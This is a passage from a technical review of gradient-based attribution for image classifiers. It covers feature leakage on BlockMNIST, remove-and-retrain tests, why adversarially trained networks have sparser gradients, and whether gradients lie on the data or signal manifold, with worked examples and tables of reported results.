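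When Shah and colleagues moved the digit from the top to the bottom, the convolutional networks' accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. The networks had seen the digit only at the top during training and had learned to recognise it only there, although one might expect a convolutional network to recognise it anywhere. Their gradients were also confined to the top.

Whether leakage is an error depends on which definition from the previous section is used. Across the dataset, a pixel in the top half is associated with the label, because half of the images have their digit there. The statistical association property therefore allows importance in both halves of every image. The mask definitions identify the signal separately for each image and include only the block with the digit.

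A faithful attribution may also mark the null block. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can base a decision on the absence of a feature. For example, a network could predict 1 whenever it finds no 0 in either half. It would be right every time, and its prediction would depend on the null block. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider attribution legitimate in every region where an informative feature could have appeared, which in BlockMNIST includes both halves. Shah and colleagues grant that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but they worry that a reader who sees a marked null block will conclude that the square pattern mattered.

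### Does the output depend on the null block?

Shah and colleagues set all pixels of the null block to zero and found that almost every prediction stayed the same. They conclude that the networks' predictions depend only on the digit. But the score can change without changing the predicted class, as in the two-feature model $2s + b$. The occlusion maps mark the null block, which suggests that this happens here.

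Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, later measured the leakage on BlockMNIST differently, as the Euclidean length of the Integrated Gradients scores in the null block. They also attacked each network in two ways, limiting either the total change to the image or the change to each pixel.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, total change limited | Accuracy, change per pixel limited |
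|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 99% | 74% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one gradient step | 3.32 | 99% | 87% | 0% |
| Adversarial, several steps | 2.31 | 99% | 93% | 28% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.46 | 95% | 83% | 21% |
| Penalty proposed by Yang and colleagues | 2.26 | 93% | 85% | 29% |

The first penalty acts on the gradient of one class's score, and the second acts on a quantity that combines the scores of all classes. Both made the network much more adversarially robust than standard training did, but the first reduced leakage by only 5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage.

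Multi-step adversarial training lowered the leakage by 37%, much less than one would expect from the nearly blank null blocks that Shah and colleagues reported. But the two results are hard to compare, because Yang and colleagues measure the size of the scores in the null block, while Shah and colleagues measure the null block's share of the top pixels. If all of a network's gradients shrank by half, its leakage would halve on the first measure and stay the same on the second.

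Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, again found leakage in a standard network, with a leakage score of 3.60 at 99.2% accuracy. They interpret this as the network relying on the null block for its decision, which contradicts what Shah and colleagues concluded from zeroing the block. The two observations can both be correct if the null block affects the network's output score but rarely changes the predicted class.

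To reduce this dependence directly, they take an image and a cleaned copy of it, then edit the weights of one layer at a time so that the original produces the copy's internal activations. With a single cleaned image, leakage fell from 3.60 to 2.42, about two thirds of its original value, and accuracy stayed at 99.0%. This supports the claim about robustness in a way that adversarial training cannot, because adversarial training changes how the network responds to everything, while the edit targets its response to the uninformative part.

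### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset. An input consists of $d$ blocks, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d\,], \qquad j \text{ drawn at random from } 1, \dots, d/2$$

The fixed unit vector $u^*$ represents the digit. The vectors $g_i$ are random noise, and $\eta$ sets its strength. The signal appears in exactly one block, which is always in the first half.

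The network has one hidden layer of rectified units and is infinitely wide. For such networks, a result by Chizat and Bach states that if training converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. This is the classifier that, for a fixed size of the weights, gives the highest possible score to the correct label of the worst-scoring example. The theorem says that if $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient satisfies, for every input,

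$$\|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = c > 0 \ \text{ for } i \le d/2, \qquad \|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = 0 \ \text{ for } i > d/2$$

The gradient is thus equally large in all blocks that could have held the signal, and it gives no hint of which one does.

The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. A positive example might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). On such inputs, the classifier in the proof computes a multiple of $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. It is always right, because one of these terms is the signal and the other four are zero. Its gradient is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) whichever of the first five blocks holds the signal.

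Summing the five positions works better than detecting each one separately because it gives a larger margin for the same total weight. The sum needs only two hidden units and reaches a margin of 0.20. A network with a separate detector for each position and sign, each outputting zero when its position is empty, would have to divide that weight among ten units, and its margin could not exceed 0.05.

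The theorem shows that one max-margin classifier leaks, but if several exist, training might reach a different one. Experiments partly address this gap, since networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-number inputs, had equal gradients at all five possible positions.

The theorem also applies only to gradients. For the sum classifier, gradient times input gives a nonzero score only to the position with the signal, because the inputs at all other positions are zero. Scoring each position by erasing it to zero does the same. The null block in BlockMNIST has nonzero pixels, so methods that multiply by the pixel values leak there too.

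Shah and colleagues compare the null block to the second half of the positions, where the signal never appears. The empty positions in the first half are a closer match, because the null block always appears where other images have a digit. The theorem predicts leakage only in these empty first-half positions.

After adversarial training with shifts of up to 0.35 in each number, networks of the same size instead had gradients that marked only the position with the signal. Separate detectors can withstand such an attack, but the sum classifier cannot, because shifting five numbers by 0.35 each moves the sum by 1.75 and reverses its sign.

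For the robust case, Shah and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that for budgets near 0.5 the best network has one detector per position and sign, which responds only when its input exceeds 1/3. With ten numbers, this cannot be correct as stated. At a budget of 0.45, an adversary can lower the signal from 1 to 0.55 and push the four empty positions to −0.45. The detector for the signal then contributes 0.55 − 0.33 = 0.22, and the other four together contribute −0.47, so the network predicts the wrong class. Detectors with a threshold of 1/2 would classify this input correctly. The conclusion about gradients still holds, because a detector that doesn't respond at an empty position has zero gradient there, whatever its exact threshold.

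### Remove-and-retrain on natural images

For natural images, nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative. One could test an attribution method by blacking out the pixels it ranks highest and measuring the drop in accuracy, but accuracy may drop only because the network was not trained on such images. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this problem by training a new network on the altered images. According to Shah and colleagues, several attribution methods in the ROAR experiments, including input gradients, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

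Shah and colleagues extend the test with DiffROAR, which compares the pixels at the two ends of the ranking:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by gradient magnitude.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
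4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means the pixels with large gradients predict the label better than those with small gradients. A random ranking scores zero on average.

For the ten-number inputs, let $k$ be 10%, so that each copy keeps one number per input. The leaking gradient ranks the first five positions equally, so the number kept is the signal one time in five. The new network is right in those cases and in half of the others, which gives an accuracy of 20% + 40% = 60%. The bottom-ranked number is always zero, so keeping it gives 50% accuracy, and DiffROAR is 60 − 50 = 10 points. A gradient that marks only the signal scores 100 − 50 = 50 points.

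| Share kept | Leaking gradient: top, bottom | DiffROAR | Gradient on the signal only: top, bottom | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60%, 50% | +10 | 100%, 50% | +50 |
| 50% | 100%, 50% | +50 | 100%, 50% | +50 |
| 90% | 100%, 90% | +10 | 100%, 50% | +50 |

At the 50% level, the test cannot distinguish the two gradients. The leaking gradient also gets a positive score at every level below 100%, so a network can pass DiffROAR even if its gradient leaks.

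Shah and colleagues applied the test to four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes). They averaged each score over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | positive at every level below 100% | positive, and 10 to 30 points higher when 10% of pixels remain |
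| Fashion MNIST | MLP | no better than random at most levels | positive at every level below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | negative below 40% | positive |

The most surprising results are the negative scores, which mean that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The size of the effect depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of pixels kept, three other standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while their adversarially trained versions scored about 15. Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets but somewhat lower ordinary accuracy.

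Feature leakage does not fully account for these results, although Shah and colleagues offer it as the likely reason. In the ten-number example, leakage pulls the score towards zero but never below it. A negative score requires smaller gradients on informative pixels than on uninformative ones, which saturation could cause if the network's response has levelled off where the evidence is already strong. Leakage also does not explain why the standard MLP passes on SVHN but not on Fashion MNIST, since the images in both datasets centre their subject.

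The SVHN result also shows that a network's gradients can rank informative pixels above uninformative ones without adversarial training, though adversarial training improved the ranking in every case.

### Objections to retraining

DiffROAR tests a model's attributions by training new networks, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this matters when features can replace each other. If a model uses only one of two such features, a new network trained on the other reaches the same accuracy, so DiffROAR is zero even for a correct attribution. Ordinary images contain many such features, which may be why the standard MLP scored near zero on Fashion MNIST.

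Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They reply that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features, and that they built BlockMNIST because retraining cannot settle the matter. When they also ran the test without retraining, the ResNets showed the same pattern as before, with standard networks failing and robust ones passing. The MLP results changed, with both standard and robust networks passing.

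Another objection is that the mask can reveal the label. Suppose an attribution method always keeps a pixel in the left corner for cats and one in the right corner for dogs. Neither pixel contains information about the animal, but a new network can tell the class from which pixel was kept and score 100%. Input gradients carry this risk because Shah and colleagues take the gradient of the predicted class's score, and the prediction is usually the true label. In a linear classifier with one set of weights per class, this gradient is the same for all images with the same prediction, so the mask alone identifies the prediction.

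Shah and colleagues argue that the way of removing pixels does not matter, because they apply it to all classes alike. On CIFAR-10, replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros did not change their results. This is some reassurance, because noise makes the outline of a mask harder to see, but a network may still learn to tell noise from image. Subtracting the two accuracies helps only if the top and bottom masks reveal the label equally well, which is not guaranteed.

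Even with a perfect retraining procedure, DiffROAR would measure whether an attribution highlights discriminative features, which is what Shah and colleagues set out to test. It would not measure whether the attribution is faithful to the model. If a standard ResNet depended on uninformative pixels, its gradients would score poorly even if they described the model perfectly.

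## Adversarially trained classifiers: why their gradients are sparser

The better DiffROAR scores of adversarially trained networks fit an observation from several years earlier. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. The maps looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. Tsipras and colleagues, who called the experiments exploratory, suggested that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too should respond to more of what people see.

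Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number, the alignment between an image and its gradient:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the alignment equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, so alignment and robustness are the same quantity. The link is looser for deep networks. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on the loss gradient. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

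Alignment compares the gradient with the whole image, including the background. At the input (1, 1), the earlier model $2s + b$, where $b$ is a random background pixel, has an alignment of $3/\sqrt{5} = 1.34$. The model $2s$, which ignores the background, has an alignment of 1, so the worse attribution scores higher on that image. The order reverses only when the average includes images with $b = -1$. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

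The gradients of adversarially trained classifiers may not look cleaner on data other than images. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that robust features are often easier to interpret in images, but that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

### What each weight costs under attack

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured the sparsity of attributions, meaning how much they concentrate on a few features. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, adversarial training produced sparser attributions with both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks. A linear model shows why this might happen.

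Let the score be $w \cdot x$ and the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The margin is $y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. An adversary may add $\delta_i$ to each feature, with $|\delta_i| \le e$. The margin becomes

$$y\, w \cdot (x + \delta) = y\, w \cdot x + \sum_i y\, w_i \delta_i$$

The adversary can choose each term of the sum separately. The worst choice is $\delta_i = -e\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which makes the term $-e|w_i|$. So the margin under attack is

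$$y\, w \cdot x - e \sum_i |w_i|$$

An attack reduces the margin by $e$ for each unit of weight, whichever feature the weight is on. If a feature's average value is $a_i y$, a unit of weight on it adds $a_i$ to the average margin, for a net change of $a_i - e$. With $e = 0.1$, a unit of weight on a feature with $a_i = 0.5$ raises the average margin under attack by 0.4. A unit on a feature with $a_i = 0.05$ lowers it by 0.05, so that feature is better left out.

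In a related result, Chalasani and colleagues prove that a single step of training shrinks the weights of features weaker than $e$ towards zero on average. The proof requires these features to be independent of the others once the label is known, which rules out suppressors.

If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the adversary can reduce the score by up to $e\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. Like the penalty on squared weights discussed earlier, this reduction is smaller when duplicated features share the weight equally. With a per-feature limit, the reduction is the same however they share it, so we should expect sparse gradients only with that limit.

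In a deep network, the gradient is no longer a list of weights. Chalasani and colleagues found that penalizing absolute weights made the attributions of logistic regression almost as sparse as adversarial training did. In their image networks, the same penalty worked much less well at similar accuracy, so sparse weights can't fully explain why adversarial training makes those networks' attributions sparser.

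### A limit theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of rectified units and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(X_i), Y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_\varepsilon(X_i, Y_i) \;+\; \lambda R(\theta)$$

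The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, $D_\varepsilon$ is the furthest an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the output in the wrong direction, which is up for class 0 and down for class 1. The third term is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. For a small per-feature budget, $D_\varepsilon$ is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the linear case but with local slopes in place of weights.

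The theorem concerns what happens as the number of examples $n$ and the number of hidden units grow while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit is one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \,\big(\mu_0(x) + \mu_1(x)\big)\, dx \;+\; \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

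Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the densities of the two classes, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty among infinitely wide networks that represent $f$. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, a penalty known to push weights to zero.

The result needs several assumptions:

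- The loss changes at a bounded rate, and a classifier whose output is extreme everywhere in the same direction does clearly worse than the best one.
- The class densities are continuous, and every point of the input region has a positive density of data.
- Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm attains the lowest expected loss.
- The budget shrinks slowly enough, and $\lambda/\varepsilon$ tends to a positive number. With $n$ hidden units, $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ would do.
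- Training comes close enough to the minimum of the objective.

The objective also matches adversarial training only for particular losses, which do not include the cross-entropy loss in their experiments.

The density assumption is strong for images. It means that every combination of pixel values can occur, whereas photographs occupy a thin surface among all possible inputs. The theorem doesn't cover perturbations that leave this surface.

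A second difficulty is that the theorem uses robustness only to select among classifiers that are already optimal, so robustness has no effect unless there are several. With cross-entropy and data everywhere in the input space, there is exactly one, because the loss is strictly convex. Standard training on unlimited data would have the same optimum. Any difference in sparsity between the two kinds of training must then come from finite data or a finite budget, where the limit theorem gives no guarantee.

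Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset with a central square where labels are random and both classes are equally likely, so every decision boundary there is equally accurate. Standard training produced a jagged boundary. Training against an adversary with a per-feature budget produced boundaries that ran partly parallel to the axes, where the gradient has a single non-zero entry. With a Euclidean budget, the boundaries were roughly diagonal. This is good evidence that the shape of the budget matters in the way the theory predicts, at least in two dimensions.

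### How sparse the gradients are

Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each budget, and examined published ResNet50s for ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the average sum of absolute gradient entries and raised the share of entries below a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, a small budget produced both effects with about the same accuracy as standard training.

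Like the leakage scores on BlockMNIST, both measures also change when the whole gradient merely shrinks. Hoyer sparsity, which they report as well, doesn't have this problem. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. Lunk and colleagues give values for a network with 4,096 hidden units that tells frogs from ships in CIFAR-10:

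| Training | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|
| Standard, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| The objective in the theorem | 0.22 |

The increase is consistent with the theory, but 0.20 is not very sparse. A gradient with 65% of its entries equal in size and the rest zero would score the same, and a map of independent, normally distributed random numbers would score 0.21. In a histogram for the ImageNet networks, most entries were also close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

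Two controls support the proposed mechanism. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay barely changed the gradient's Hoyer sparsity. Training against a Euclidean adversary lowered the sum of the gradient's absolute entries but did not make the gradient sparser by that measure, and larger perturbation budgets made it slightly less sparse.

Lunk and colleagues also computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores for a photograph of a hummingbird. These maps too were sparser and more structured in the robust networks. A sparse, structured map therefore does not indicate that the marked pixels are evidence for the class.

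### A hundred weak features

A sparse gradient can miss most of the signal, as in this example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Given the label, another hundred features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 1.

Each weak feature alone predicts the label with only 58% accuracy. The average of all 100 has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. If an adversary shifts each feature by 0.4 against the label, the mean becomes $-0.2y$ and the accuracy falls to about 2%.

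| Linear classifier | Features with a non-zero gradient | Accuracy | Accuracy with shifts of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 100 | 98% | 2% |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Best combination of all | 101 | 99% | 6% |

The best combination weights $x_1$ by 2.94 and each weak feature by 0.4. In absolute values, 7% of the gradient of this combination lies on $x_1$. The rest is spread over a hundred features that each look like noise on their own, so an observer would probably call the map diffuse. The robust classifier has a perfectly sparse gradient because it ignores these hundred informative features, which lowers its accuracy by four points.

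Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for every classifier on such data. If an attack can shift features by at least twice the weak features' mean, any classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under attack. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that tell a handwritten 5 from a 7. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

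All 101 features count as signal under each of the four definitions compared earlier, because every feature depends on the label and leaving any of them in the remainder would leave information about the label there. So the standard model's gradient is both faithful and discriminative, while the robust model's gradient is faithful but covers only one of the 101 features.

A sparse gradient can also fail in the opposite way, by marking a feature that carries no information about the label. If we add 98 blank features to the two-channel example and let the adversary shift each feature by 0.3, the best classifier considered in that example still computes $x_1 - x_2$. Its gradient is non-zero on two of the hundred features, and half of it lies on the suppressor.

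### Predictive patterns that look like noise

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates positively with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation. Each weak feature above is useful but not robustly useful, because its average product with the label drops from 0.2 to −0.2 under attack. Whether real images contain many such features has to be tested by experiment.

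Their main experiment isolates such features as follows:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and pick another class at random, for example "cat".
2. Add a barely visible perturbation that makes a standard network predict "cat".
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images in the standard way and test it on ordinary, unperturbed ones.

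Almost every training image looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network reached good accuracy on the ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are actually correlated with cats, and standard networks must be using them. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features a robust network uses. A network given standard training on these images withstood attacks fairly well.

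They conclude that forcing a standard network's attribution map to look meaningful to people hides features that the network relies on, and that getting a map that is both readable and faithful requires changing how the network is trained.

Two later papers qualify this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small parts of patterns people recognise, so they may be more interpretable than the perturbations suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for the second kind.

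A noisy gradient on an ordinary photograph may therefore reflect useful patterns, arbitrary sensitivity or both, and a reader cannot tell which by looking at it. The gradient can be faithful to the model in either case. BlockMNIST avoids this ambiguity because its null block is identical in every image and so cannot contain a predictive pattern.

### Sparser maps that can be less stable

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) tested whether sparser attributions are also more stable. It compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps after an early layer, mixes the channels and adds the result back to the original maps. The datasets were Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

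They used three main measures on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly:

- The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when a single feature has them all.
- Relative output stability (ROS) compares an image with nearby images that get the same prediction. It divides the relative change in the attribution by the change in the network's output scores and takes the worst case. Lower is better.
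- ROAD removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step, fills the gaps by noisy interpolation and records how far performance drops. A larger drop means a more faithful ranking.

The table gives results for the plain input gradient. Each cell lists the values for standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
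|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 9.5, 67.7, 66.8 | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 4.8, 54.3, 53.9 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 | 1.6, 12.2, 13.5 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the gradients clearly sparser on the first two datasets and slightly sparser on ImageNette. The adversarially trained ImageNette network was only 12% accurate under attack, so it is a weak test of the effect of robustness. Integrated Gradients also became sparser on all three datasets, for example from 0.61 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10.

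Adversarial training made ROS worse in every case. Smoothing with this Gaussian filter recovered part of the loss on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and it never made ROS better than under standard training. Stability did improve by a different measure. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image without changing the prediction, the maps of the adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure, and smoothing helped further.

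Some of the increase in ROS may come from its formula. A robust network's outputs move less when the input changes, which makes the denominator smaller. The numerator divides each change in attribution by the original attribution, so it is inflated by small attributions, and sparse maps have many of these. A pixel whose attribution goes from 0.01 to 0.02 has a relative change of 1, while one that goes from 1.00 to 1.01 has a relative change of 0.01. ROS could thus rise even if the map changed no more than before in absolute terms.

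The ROAD column matters most for the question of distractors. On Fashion MNIST, the Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 while ROAD stayed almost the same, so the gradient became much more concentrated but no better at ranking the pixels the network depends on. The ROAD score for Integrated Gradients did rise on the other two datasets, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette.

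Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated the maps' sufficiency as explanations on a five-point scale, giving 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively, although the networks they trusted more were less accurate. The students could not know which pixels each network depended on, so their ratings reflect how plausible the maps looked.

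## Classifiers trained at graded strengths of robustness: gradients on and off the data manifold

The gradients of robust classifiers have another property that sparsity does not explain. Repeatedly changing any photograph in the direction that raises a robust network's score for "dog" makes it start to look like a dog, while doing the same with a standard network only makes it noisier. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named such gradients "perceptually aligned" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust networks respond little to changes that never occur in real images, so their gradients point along the directions in which real images do vary. To test this explanation, which also bears on attributions, they trained the same network at many strengths of robustness.

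### The data manifold and the signal manifold

When a camera photographs a slowly turning cup, each image has thousands of pixels, but the cup's angle determines them all. The photographs therefore lie on a curve in the space of all possible images. This curve is an example of a data manifold, which can also have more dimensions. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which a small change produces another possible photograph. Turning the cup slightly moves the image in one of these directions, but brightening a single pixel does not.

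An example with three features shows how the signal manifold differs from the data manifold. Let $s$ be the brightness of an object, which depends on the label. Let $b$ be the brightness of the background, which varies independently of $s$ and the label, and let $z$ be a dead pixel that is always 0. The data manifold is the plane $z = 0$. The signal manifold keeps only the features that the mask marks as signal, here $s$. Changing $b$ moves a point off the signal manifold but keeps it on the data manifold, while changing $z$ moves it off both.

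Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. Gradients lie on that manifold only if the model ignores $b$ as well as $z$. But much of their evidence concerns changes like those in $z$.

### Two ratios that agree for small noise

They measure a model's behaviour at an input $x$ with two ratios. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that is perpendicular to the tangent space. Let $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$ be the part of the gradient that lies in the tangent space. Then

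$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The ratio $\rho_1$ measures relative off-manifold robustness, and $\rho_2$ measures on-manifold gradient alignment. Low values are good in both cases.

Suppose the manifold is the first axis and the gradient is (3, 1). The part of the gradient off the manifold is (0, 1), so $\rho_2 = 1/(9+1) = 0.1$. If we add independent noise $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of variance $\sigma^2$, to the two features, the output changes by $3u_1 + u_2$, whose expected square is $10\sigma^2$. Off-manifold noise alone changes the output by $u_2$, whose expected square is $\sigma^2$, so $\rho_1 = \sigma^2/(10\sigma^2) = 0.1$ as well.

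The general proof follows the same steps. For small noise, the output changes by $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the expected square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. For off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the expected square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f - \nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2$. The $\sigma^2$ cancels in their ratio, which leaves $\rho_2$. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement, but it is useful because it turns a statement about a picture of the gradient into one about the model's outputs.

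$\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ no longer agree when the noise is large. For example, $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 10x_2^2$ again has gradient (3, 1) at the origin. As the standard deviation of the noise increases from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1, $\rho_1$ rises from 0.10 to 0.31 to 0.97, while $\rho_2$ stays at 0.1. A gradient that lies close to the manifold therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of erasing a feature, which is usually a large change.

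### Why an undirected penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Common ways of making a network robust do not know where the manifold is. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, for instance, punishes every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still acts unevenly, because the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

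Some on-manifold gradient is necessary to tell the classes apart, so reducing that part lowers accuracy. Training can reduce the off-manifold part without lowering accuracy, since the loss $\ell$ is computed only on real images.

This leaves the question of why a standard network has an off-manifold gradient in the first place. For the dead pixel the answer is simple. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and that input is always 0. The weight keeps whatever random value it had at the start. (If the pixel always read 1, training would adjust its weight, but only as a constant added to the unit's input.)

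Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this into a theorem. They consider networks with one hidden layer of $m$ rectified units, of which training changes only the first-layer weights. The data have $d$ features but lie in a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ directions unused. If $k$ units are active at an input, then with high probability the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

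$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With 784 features, 28 used directions and half of the units active, this comes to 0.49. More training does not lower it. Melamed and colleagues show that, under further conditions, a step in one fixed off-manifold direction can flip the prediction for any data point, and only the size of the step depends on the point.

Weight decay slowly removes the leftover weights. Each step multiplies them by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, 37% of the initial value remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. Starting from smaller random weights has a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues shrank the initial first-layer weights of a three-layer network. As the argument about penalties predicts, attacks off the subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within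 it needed about the same as before.

Real images fit the theorem only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance, but the data still varies slightly along the others. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

The argument also doesn't cover $b$, since a varying background is part of the data manifold. An independent background loses its weight because using it only adds noise to the score, so reducing that weight lowers both the loss and the penalty. For a suppressor, the loss and the penalty conflict, as the two-channel example showed.

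### Do the gradients of an optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold?

Srinivas and colleagues also claim a theorem about the signal manifold itself, namely that the input gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier lie on it. Since true probabilities are undefined for impossible images, they first blur the data distribution so that every input has some density. The proof then begins with an identity:

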